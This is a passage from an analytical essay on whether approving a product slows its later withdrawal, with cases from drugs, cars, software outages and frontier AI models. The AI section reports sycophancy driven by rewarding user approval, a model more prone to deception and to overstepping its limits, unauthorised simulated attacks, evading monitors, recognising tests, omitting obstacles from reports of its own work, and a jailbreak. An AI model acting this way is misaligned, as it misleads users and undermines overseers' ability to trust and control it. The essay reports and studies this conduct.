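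GM's own delay looks more like lock-in. Under self-certification, someone inside the company still signs off. In 2002 a GM engineer approved the switch although it turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. In 2006 he approved a stronger version without giving it a new part number, which later misled colleagues investigating why only older cars had the problem. GM had also classed the stalling as a customer convenience issue, so for years its engineers didn't treat the complaints as evidence about safety. Mediator's official category had misled French regulators in much the same way.

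The Volkswagen case is of limited use as an example of self-certification because American and European regulators had approved the company's diesels before sale. The United States lets carmakers certify crash safety themselves, but it requires an EPA certificate for emissions before a car goes on sale. The approved diesels contained software that cut pollution during official tests and let it rise on the road.

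| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | European Commission scientists report that diesel cars emit far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in tests |
| Spring 2014 | Researchers at West Virginia University report the same for two Volkswagen models |
| December 2014 | Volkswagen starts an American recall that it says will solve the problem |
| May 2015 | California's regulator begins retesting repaired cars and finds that they still pollute |
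| 3 September 2015 | Volkswagen admits to the software |
| 18 September 2015 | The EPA makes the case public |
| 15 October 2015 | Germany orders a recall of 2.4 million cars |

Volkswagen confessed after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesels until it explained its emissions test results. An American emissions certificate covers one model year, so the company needed a new approval every year, and regulators could withhold it without first proving fraud. This is good evidence that an approval step can speed up later action if the approval expires.

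European approvals of a car type did not have to be renewed each year. The Commission's 2011 findings concerned diesels in general and didn't show that anyone had cheated, but they gave national authorities a reason to investigate, and few did. Germany acted within four weeks of the EPA's announcement. Italy was less willing to act against Fiat. In 2016 German officials told Italy that some Fiat diesels reduced their pollution controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test lasted. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the accusation, and under the rules at the time only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval.

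Italy's response fits the lock-in view well, because a foreign authority that had not been involved in the approval judged the same cars more harshly. But Fiat was also an important Italian employer, so, as in Boeing's case, economic interests may explain the response instead. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers.

No published study seems to compare how quickly carmakers recall cars under self-certification and under type approval. The comparison would be hard because large carmakers sell the same models in America and Europe and often recall them everywhere at once. For example, GM also used the faulty ignition switch in the Opel GT, a sports car it sold in Europe. European approval hadn't revealed the fault, and GM recalled the car along with the American models in 2014.

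### How far the delays can be compared

Only the ephedra delay can be measured in roughly the same way as the drug delays in the Oxford reviews. The median delay for drugs launched after 1960 was three years. Ephedra took eleven years from the first reports to the ban, which would put it in the slowest quarter of those drugs. Even this comparison is unfair to the FDA, because the Oxford delays end when the first country withdraws a drug.

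The asbestos delay depends almost entirely on the starting date. It is 45 years if counted from the EPA's announcement in 1979, but less than eight if counted from the 2016 reform, which gave the agency a workable power to act. The ignition switch delay is counted from a death that investigators linked to the switch only later, so hindsight makes the delay longer.

These are also notorious cases, remembered because they went badly, so they should be compared with Mediator or Vioxx, not the median drug. Ephedra took longer to remove than Vioxx, which took just over four years, but less time than Mediator, which took about 14. Some unapproved products have been removed very quickly. In 1937 FDA inspectors tracked down most of the poisonous elixir of sulfanilamide within weeks, because it killed people in days and doctors could identify the cause. Ephedra's harm was harder to identify because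 its victims had heart attacks and strokes, which also happen to people who have never taken it.

### The reply from the lock-in side

These delays are compatible with the lock-in view, because unapproved products also have people with an interest in keeping them on sale. By 1999 Metabolife's revenue exceeded a billion dollars a year, and Americans were taking billions of doses of ephedra. The companies, their customers and sympathetic members of Congress would have resisted a ban whether or not the FDA had approved the products. The cases show that long delays can happen without sign-off, but they don't rule out that sign-off adds further delay.

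An approved product could leave the market sooner than an unapproved one even if approval makes officials slower to act on evidence of harm. Suppose an unapproved product takes ten years to remove, with six years to gather evidence and four to decide what to do. Approval might cut the first stage to two years, because the maker has run trials and must report complaints, but lengthen the second to six, because officials are defending their decision. The approved product would then be removed after eight years, including the two years added by lock-in.

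Congress had in effect approved these products in bulk. In 1976 it let companies go on selling existing chemicals without any review, and in 1994 it did the same for supplement ingredients already on the market. A blanket permission of this kind can shift the burden of proof as much as an individual approval does. But it doesn't support Carpenter's argument about reputation. The FDA was slow to ban ephedra and the EPA was slow to ban asbestos, even though neither agency had vouched for the product and so neither had to admit a mistake by banning it.

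The 2016 chemicals law may eventually allow a better test. The EPA must now decide whether a new chemical is safe before anyone can sell it, while older chemicals stay on sale until the agency restricts them. Researchers could compare how quickly it responds to equally strong evidence of harm from chemicals it has cleared and chemicals it has never reviewed. The same agency would make both decisions under the same standard of unreasonable risk.

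## Software: change approval and the speed of rollback

Software companies approve and undo changes far more often than regulators approve and ban products. The 23 firms in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, averaged 35,000 changes each to their live systems in 2019. Surveys of software staff link approval by an outside board with slower recovery from failures, as the lock-in view predicts. But the surveys can't show whether recovery was slower because people defended changes they had approved or because repairs also had to wait for approval.

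### How engineers release and undo a change

Engineers keep their code in a version control system, which stores every earlier version and records who changed what. In peer review, a colleague reads a change before it goes live. Many large companies also have a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that authorises and schedules changes. An engineer at the bank Morgan Stanley counted 81 steps to prepare and approve the paperwork for one line of code, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

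Several techniques make a release easier to undo:

| Technique | How engineers release the change | How they undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Send 10% of users to the new version, then gradually more | Send those users back to the old version |
| Blue/green deployment | Run the old and new versions side by side and move users across | Move users back |
| Feature flag | Put the new function behind a switch | Turn the switch off, without a new release |
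| Redeployment | Replace the old version | Reinstall the last good version from version control |

### What the surveys found

The best-known research comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme that Forsgren, Humble and Kim began and Google now owns. *Accelerate* reported that approval from outside the team was "negatively correlated with lead time, deployment frequency, and restore time". Lead time is the time from finished code to a live change, and restore time is how long a team takes to repair service after a failure.

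Forsgren and her colleagues meant that approval boards are associated with worse performance on all three measures, although the sentence, read literally, would associate boards with shorter outages. They added that outside approval "certainly slows things down". They found no relationship between outside approval and the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure.

The finding about failures comes from a December 2013 survey. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) describes more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries and acknowledges that the sample wasn't truly random. Humble wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) that outside approval slowed releases significantly while doing "almost nothing to improve stability". This is weaker evidence against approval boards than it sounds, because the survey found no strong relationship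 between the fail rate and any practice, including automated testing, which most engineers consider useful.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined the question again, with almost 1,000 respondents. People whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Teams in that group typically took between a week and a month to restore service, while the best teams took less than an hour. But DORA formed the groups from four measures combined, so the 2.6 figure doesn't describe restore time alone. The report also says earlier research found that heavy approval was negatively correlated with change failure rates, whereas *Accelerate* had found no correlation.

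People who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top-performing group, so some of the harm may come from confusing procedures rather than approval itself. DORA now recommends peer review backed by automated tests, and would leave boards to coordinate teams and advise on business decisions. A separate survey, Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, found that the firms best at managing changes relied much less on manual approval.

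### Whether approval is the cause

The surveys asked people to describe their own organisations at a single point in time. In 2019 DORA recruited respondents through email lists, social media and word of mouth, so most of them probably already knew the methods DORA favoured and may have shared its low opinion of approval boards. Toby Weston, who helped run the survey at Deutsche Bank, warns in the Team Topologies article that experienced teams may rate themselves more harshly than beginners.

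Firms with fragile systems may also choose heavier approval because their releases keep failing. Suppose a failure takes one hour to repair on a modern system and 20 hours on an old one, regardless of who approved the change. If 80% of systems are old at firms with approval boards, their average repair takes 16.2 hours. If only 20% are old at firms without boards, their average is 4.8 hours. In a survey, firms with boards would appear to take more than three times as long to repair failures, even though the boards have no effect on repair time.

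The FCA had better data, because it counted changes and incidents in firms' own records. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board hadn't rejected any all year. That suggests boards catch little, though people may avoid submitting poor work because they know a board will review it. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, but they were also larger and more complex.

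However, firms that had governed changes for longer scored better on a measure that included how long incidents lasted. Their governance arrangements cover much more than a board's approval, but the result counts against the idea that oversight in general slows recovery.

### Attachment or a queue

If approval does slow repairs, the cause may be the approval queue rather than lock-in of the kind Carpenter described. Under lock-in, people attached to an approved change are slow to admit that it has failed. A queue can delay the repair even when everyone agrees within minutes that the change was a mistake. If a board meets once a week and faults appear at random, a repair that needs its approval waits three and a half days on average.

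DORA measures restore time from the detection of a problem to its repair, so the figure combines the two delays. DORA advises companies to make their normal approval process fast enough to use for emergency changes too, which fits the queue explanation better.

Many companies approve urgent repairs faster than other changes. The firms in the FCA's review made more than 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, with quicker checks than usual, and only 1.5% caused a new incident. The true figure may be higher, because staff may record problems caused by a repair under the incident that is already open. Still, the recorded rate gives no sign that approving repairs faster is reckless.

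Slow approval can also make rollback more disruptive. DORA found support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release changes less often and in larger batches. If a release contains 50 changes and one is faulty, rolling back the release also removes the 49 good ones, perhaps including a security fix. A team that releases changes one at a time can remove the faulty one and keep the rest.

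Researchers could separate the effect of attachment from that of queues by comparing failures that followed an approved change with failures that didn't, such as a power cut at a data centre. Attachment should slow recovery only when there is an approved change to defend, while a queue should slow any repair that needs approval. DORA's measure included both kinds of failure until 2023, but since then it has covered only failures caused by a change (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*). None of these surveys compares the two kinds at firms with and without boards.

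### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers. The company regularly sends these computers small files describing new kinds of attack to look for. In July 2024, one of these files made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed Windows.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 | This new type of file passes a stress test, and CrowdStrike releases the first one |
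| 8–24 April | CrowdStrike releases three more, which work as expected |
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike puts the good version back |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% of its customers' Windows machines are online again |

CrowdStrike rolled back the file 78 minutes after releasing it. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) doesn't give the time of the first crash report, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time went to detecting the problem and how much to responding. Even so, CrowdStrike can't have spent long defending the file before withdrawing it.

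CrowdStrike reversed the faulty update in 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. On the same day, CrowdStrike told customers in *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) that machines switched on after 05:27 would be safe. But CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so many affected machines crashed again before they could download the good file. Technicians often had to go to each machine and delete the faulty file. Recovery took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as reversing the update.

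The earlier approvals did contribute to the failure, but their effect came before the release. According to CrowdStrike's review, the company relied on the March stress test, an automated checking program and the success of previous files when it released the July file. A bug in the checking program let the file pass. Nobody had first run that file on a test machine, which would have crashed.

CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent the smaller files to everyone at once because new attacks spread quickly. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that it now releases these files in stages too, pausing at each stage and rolling back if problems appear. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped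 there, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. A faster rollback would have helped much less than a smaller first release, because each machine crashed soon after it received the file.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In 2012 it updated the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gave its account in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

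| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system begins e-mailing staff about an error, and sends 97 messages before trading starts |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the other seven servers, which makes the problem worse |
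| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

The rollback failed because the old version was no longer safe. Knight's servers still contained a trading function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't test Power Peg again. The 2012 update reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Seven servers had the new code and handled the signal correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the signal started Power Peg, which kept trading because its count no longer worked. When staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, the signal started Power Peg there too.

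Knight's staff had restored the old code, but customers' orders were still arriving with the new signal. Disconnecting the servers from the exchanges would have stopped the trading without anyone having to find the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect them.

Stopping the orders didn't undo the trades. Knight was left with net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the failure.

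Sign-off can't explain the delay, because Knight had no written procedure for approving changes to this program. Its staff also quickly suspected the new code and tried to remove it, so they don't seem to have been defending it. The SEC concluded that a check by a second technician could have prevented the failure. This supports peer review, but it is little evidence for or against approval boards, because their members would be unlikely to inspect the eight servers themselves.

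The 97 e-mails gave Knight almost an hour and a half's warning. Staff generally didn't read such messages, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. This was a failure of detection, though the e-mails' importance is easier to see in hindsight.

### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Microsoft's Azure Front Door directs internet traffic to customers' websites and to many of Microsoft's own services. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration spread through it worldwide. Microsoft had automated checks to block bad configurations, but a software defect let this one bypass them, according to the company's statement in The Stack.

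The disruption began at 15:45 UTC, according to Microsoft's notice, copied in IsDown's *Information* (2025). According to the timeline in InfoQ (2025), Microsoft blocked further changes at 17:30 and began restoring the "last known good" configuration at 17:40. The disruption ended at 00:05 the next day. Microsoft therefore took just under two hours to start the rollback and almost six and a half hours more to complete it. It had to reload many servers and return traffic to them gradually, because the first ones back could have been overloaded and failed again.

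The saved configuration may have been faulty too. Mishra writes in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, a post on a personal blog, that engineers had to edit the saved configuration by hand before they could use it. By this account, the bad configuration passed its health check and caused crashes only afterwards, so an automatic system that saves whatever passes the check would save the faulty configuration as the good version.

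Microsoft also stopped customers from changing their own configurations until 5 November while it added safeguards. It now aims to restore the service to its last good configuration automatically in about ten minutes. Microsoft explains in a later post that it has also added a separate process to each server that tries out every new configuration first, so that a bad one crashes only that process.

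A rollback can need testing like any other change. During another Azure incident, on 30 September 2026, engineers decided at 23:55 UTC to undo an earlier performance change. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that they began 80 minutes later, in a single region, and checked the results there before going further. Knight's experience makes that caution easy to defend, but it lengthens the outage if the rollback turns out to be safe.

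Switching off one function can be much quicker than restoring a whole system. On 12 June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud disrupted services worldwide. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, prepared an off-switch for the faulty function after about 25 minutes, and finished rolling it out within 40, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025). Some larger regions took longer to recover.

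Google had released that code region by region two weeks earlier without finding the fault. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a policy change to trigger it. The policy change then reached every region almost at once. Staged rollout protects users only if the new code runs for early users and the data it depends on also spreads in stages.

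### Why software usually reverses faster than drugs

CrowdStrike and Google took little more than an hour at most to undo their mistakes, while drugs have often stayed on sale for years after the first report of harm. Much of the difference has nothing to do with approval. A company that runs its own servers can see errors within minutes and check whether they began after its last change, while a doctor may see one patient with liver failure and have no reason to suspect a drug. The software company can also return to a working earlier version, so its users lose only a new feature, whereas withdrawing a drug can leave patients without an equally good treatment. And because the company controls the servers, it can make the change itself, without needing thousands of pharmacies and doctors to act. OpenAI had all of these advantages when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o.

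Companies lose these advantages when a change alters data. If an update miscalculates every customer's bank balance, putting the old program back leaves the wrong balances in place, and customers may already have spent money they didn't have. The new version may also have saved records in a form that the old version can't read. Engineers can restore a backup, but that erases every genuine transaction recorded since the backup was made.

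Rollback is also slower when the software runs on somebody else's device. A phone, car or infusion pump that is offline will keep the faulty version until it reconnects, and one that no longer starts may need a technician, as CrowdStrike's customers found.

App stores reintroduce an approval step for rollbacks. A developer who finds a serious fault in an iPhone app can restore the earlier version only by submitting the old code to Apple as a new update and waiting for review. Apple offers a faster review for urgent repairs, but users still have to install the update. Developers often reduce the problem by building feature flags into the app, which let them turn off a faulty function from their own servers without Apple's review.

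## Frontier AI models: what has been withdrawn and who can order it

Most frontier models run on their developers' own servers, so undoing a release should be quick if technical difficulty is what causes delay. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI undid a faulty update within days, but took six months to retire an older model after its users objected to losing it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic shut off two models within hours. No government had formally licensed any of these models, so if anyone was defending an earlier sign-off, it was mainly the company's own.

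### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Before the launch, some expert testers had disliked how the model behaved, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI decided not to hold the update back on the testers' opinion alone, and later called this "the wrong call".

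The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had started rewarding the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and it also looked at thumbs-up ratings, among other results, in user trials. A model trained to win approval would probably do well in such a trial whether or not its answers were good for people. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

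| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor early use and conclude that something is wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

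The first fix came about two days after the release was complete, and the whole episode lasted five days. This is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in, because the company had overruled its testers but reversed itself as soon as users' reactions supported the testers. However, reversing was unusually easy because the decision was only days old, the previous version was ready to use, and hardly anyone had come to depend on the new one.

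Changing the system prompt also made it easier for OpenAI to act early, because it was a milder step than replacing the model. Carpenter found that the FDA lacked this kind of step. The change reduced much of the harm before OpenAI had to replace the model.

OpenAI then promised stricter checks before release. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also planned a new test phase with volunteers. These changes make a bad release less likely, but OpenAI didn't set a rule for how much evidence it would need to withdraw a model that people are already using.

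### The retirement of GPT-4o

Removing GPT-4o altogether proved much harder than undoing one update.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| Within days | After users protest, OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying subscribers |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits blame ChatGPT for suicides and mental breakdowns |
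| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it |

The lawsuits allege that GPT-4o drew vulnerable people into emotional dependence and encouraged some of them to harm themselves. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. When it announced the retirement, it gave the commercial reason that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

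About five and a half months passed between the first of these lawsuits and the retirement. Not all of that was reaction time, because OpenAI took smaller steps in the meantime. In September 2025 it began passing some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to other models, and it also introduced parental controls. It is also unclear whether the lawsuits caused the retirement, since OpenAI had tried to remove GPT-4o before the Raines sued.

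The company that had approved GPT-4o wanted to replace it and customers resisted, contrary to the lock-in view. Many who protested described the model as a friend or a source of comfort. If the lawsuits are right about the harm, this attachment made GPT-4o both dangerous for some people and hard to withdraw. Doctors face a similar problem with drugs that cause dependence, because stopping them suddenly can also hurt the patient.

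The retirement was also incomplete. It applied to ChatGPT, but outside developers could keep using GPT-4o in their own products through OpenAI's programming interface.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI had evidence of similar faults in GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September, and in its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October.

OpenAI cancelled the successor's release after it did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to overstep its limits to finish a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* includes a quote that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

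News of the cancellation broke on 28 September. On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra, the model customers were already using. AISI found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew or restricted GPT-6 Astra in response. It went on to release newer models:

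- OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, so the September cancellation had covered only the Astra version of GPT-6.1.
- On 17 November the company released two more models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as its frontier model for the hardest projects.

The new models were not clearly better behaved. According to OpenAI's own account of its tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

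### Whether this was lock-in

OpenAI cancelled an unreleased model because it deceived people and overstepped its instructions, but kept selling a released model after an outside body found that it also overstepped its instructions. This difference is consistent with lock-in, but there are at least four other explanations.

The unreleased model may have been worse. Jain compared it unfavourably with earlier models, which presumably included GPT-6 Astra. The evidence about GPT-6 Astra was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. AISI found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be accurate, since a model can behave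 well in ordinary coding work and badly in the situations that AISI set up.

The AISI result is also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation and might have behaved differently with real targets. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

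OpenAI also had to consider what customers would use instead. The obvious replacement was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done worse on OpenAI's own measure. Suppose GPT-6 Astra did 10 units of harm a month, GPT-5.6 Sol would do 8, and the disruption of moving everyone back would do another 12. The switch would prevent 2 units a month, so it would take six months to offset the disruption. OpenAI released the next Astra only 50 days after the AISI report. If GPT-5.6 Sol was the more harmful model, switching back would have increased the total harm.

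Safeguards are a third possible reason, because a released model runs behind filters and monitoring that a test may leave out. *Safety overview* describes how OpenAI checks for misbehaviour whenever outside customers let GPT-6 Astra use tools. OpenAI rates the model's cyber abilities as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. At that level, it requires safeguards against misuse by criminals and against harmful actions the model takes on its own.

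A model can behave very differently with and without its safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a later study of whether models could break into a simulated company network, switched off the cyber safeguards and warned that the results don't reflect public use. But monitoring is an incomplete safeguard, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that some of those monitors read.

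Finally, customers had built work around the model on sale, while nobody outside OpenAI depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. This difference explains less than it might seem to, because cancelling a model is also expensive, and OpenAI accepted the losses. Jackson reports that some users threatened to move to Anthropic, and the news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

The November release is the best evidence against lock-in. By then OpenAI had seen the AISI report, and it still approved new models whose alignment was about as good as GPT-6 Astra's. Since OpenAI accepted that level of alignment in new models, its decision to keep selling Astra can be explained without any special attachment to the older model.

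However, the old model may have influenced the standard. A company that judges each new model against the last one will find it hard to reject a model for faults that its current product already has. On this reading, the September approval made GPT-6 Astra's faults look normal, more than it made OpenAI defend the model. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because newer models are better at recognising tests. To find out which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know what score OpenAI required before September and whether it required the same one in November.

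OpenAI did become more cautious in how it described the model. Six days after the release, it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's tests, to say that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A company determined to defend its approval would have had little reason to add this, though adding a caveat is a much smaller step than withdrawing a product.

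OpenAI acted faster on evidence that arrived before a release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. On 30 October it reported that an early version with the outer layer of filters switched off rarely refused a certain kind of dangerous request. By 6 November, a week later, OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model 11 days after that.

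SecureBio's finding was easier to fix than the one in the AISI report, so comparing the two is unfair. SecureBio had found one specific gap, which OpenAI could close with further training, and the filters planned for public use already blocked these requests. AISI had found a general tendency to act without permission, which nobody knows how to remove in a week. A change before release also doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so a company that cared only about the disruption of reversing a decision would show the same pattern.

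### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In these cases OpenAI decided what to do about its own products. In June 2026 the US government made such a decision for a company for the first time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June in which the government ordered it to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

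Anthropic shut both models off for all customers that day, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider controls that check users' nationality. Without such controls, a company has to withdraw a model from all users to comply with an order that covers only some of them.

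The Commerce Department sent the letter under export control law, which lets the government restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards.

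If Anthropic's account is right, the evidence was weak. The technique was mainly to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company added that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that it had admitted this when it launched Fable 5. The government's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic left anything out.

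The order lasted 18 days. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted it, and Fable 5 returned the next day, DW reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and that exporting them no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

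Helping to test Fable 5 didn't make the government slow to act against it. In the weeks before the launch, American and British officials and private organisations had worked with Anthropic's staff, spending thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. But taking part in testing didn't amount to approval, and officials had not publicly vouched for Fable 5, so they could shut it down without admitting a mistake.

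Anthropic, which had approved the release, opposed the reversal. This is consistent with the lock-in view, but also with Anthropic having a good case. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak, which is an argument about the disruption a reversal would cause. But it also argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It therefore considered the evidence too weak even to block a launch, and wasn't asking for a gentler standard just because the model was already out.

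The government's speed was not clearly beneficial in this case, because acting within hours on a false alarm also does harm, and customers lost the models for more than two weeks. The episode resembles the FDA's warning about rosiglitazone more than the delay over Vioxx, except that Anthropic could soon offer its models again.

### Who can order a reversal

No federal law written for AI lets an American official withdraw a frontier model because it is unsafe. As of December 2026, the existing powers to withdraw one come from older laws, European rules and the companies' own policies.

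| Source of authority | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government review | Nothing |
| US export controls | Commerce can require a licence for foreign access | Commerce can cut off foreign access, as in June 2026 |
| Senate draft (not law) | Government could block unsafe models | No published text |
| EU AI Act | Developers must assess and reduce risks, without needing approval | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
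| California and New York laws | Developers must publish safety plans | Developers must report serious incidents |
| Company frameworks | Company tests and decides | Company decides, with few fixed rules |

Review under **Executive Order 14409** is voluntary and happens only before release, so the government has no licence to revoke later. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless describes it as licensing in practice. In October it was still unclear which models the administration's framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

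The order against Anthropic strengthens the case for calling the system de facto licensing. A developer may be free to refuse a voluntary review, but it now knows that the Commerce Department can cut off a model in an afternoon, so it may treat a request to delay a launch as an instruction. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It wrote that the June order didn't follow those principles.

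**The Senate draft** would create such a power, at least over models not yet released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would be legally required to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September they were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

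A power limited to blocking releases could have stopped GPT-6 Astra before 3 September, but not after AISI published its findings on 28 September. Officials would then find it even harder to act than the FDA does with approved drugs, because the FDA at least has a procedure for withdrawing them, although it is slow. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead require developers to keep the technical means to shut down a released model.

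**The EU AI Act** provides the clearest power over models already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

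Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model in Europe, but those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If reputation is the main cause of lock-in, the Commission should find it easy to act, because it has never vouched for any model. But it has to build the case for withdrawal itself. American regulators had to do the same for ephedra and asbestos, and they were slow. A withdrawal order also couldn't remove open weights that people had already downloaded.

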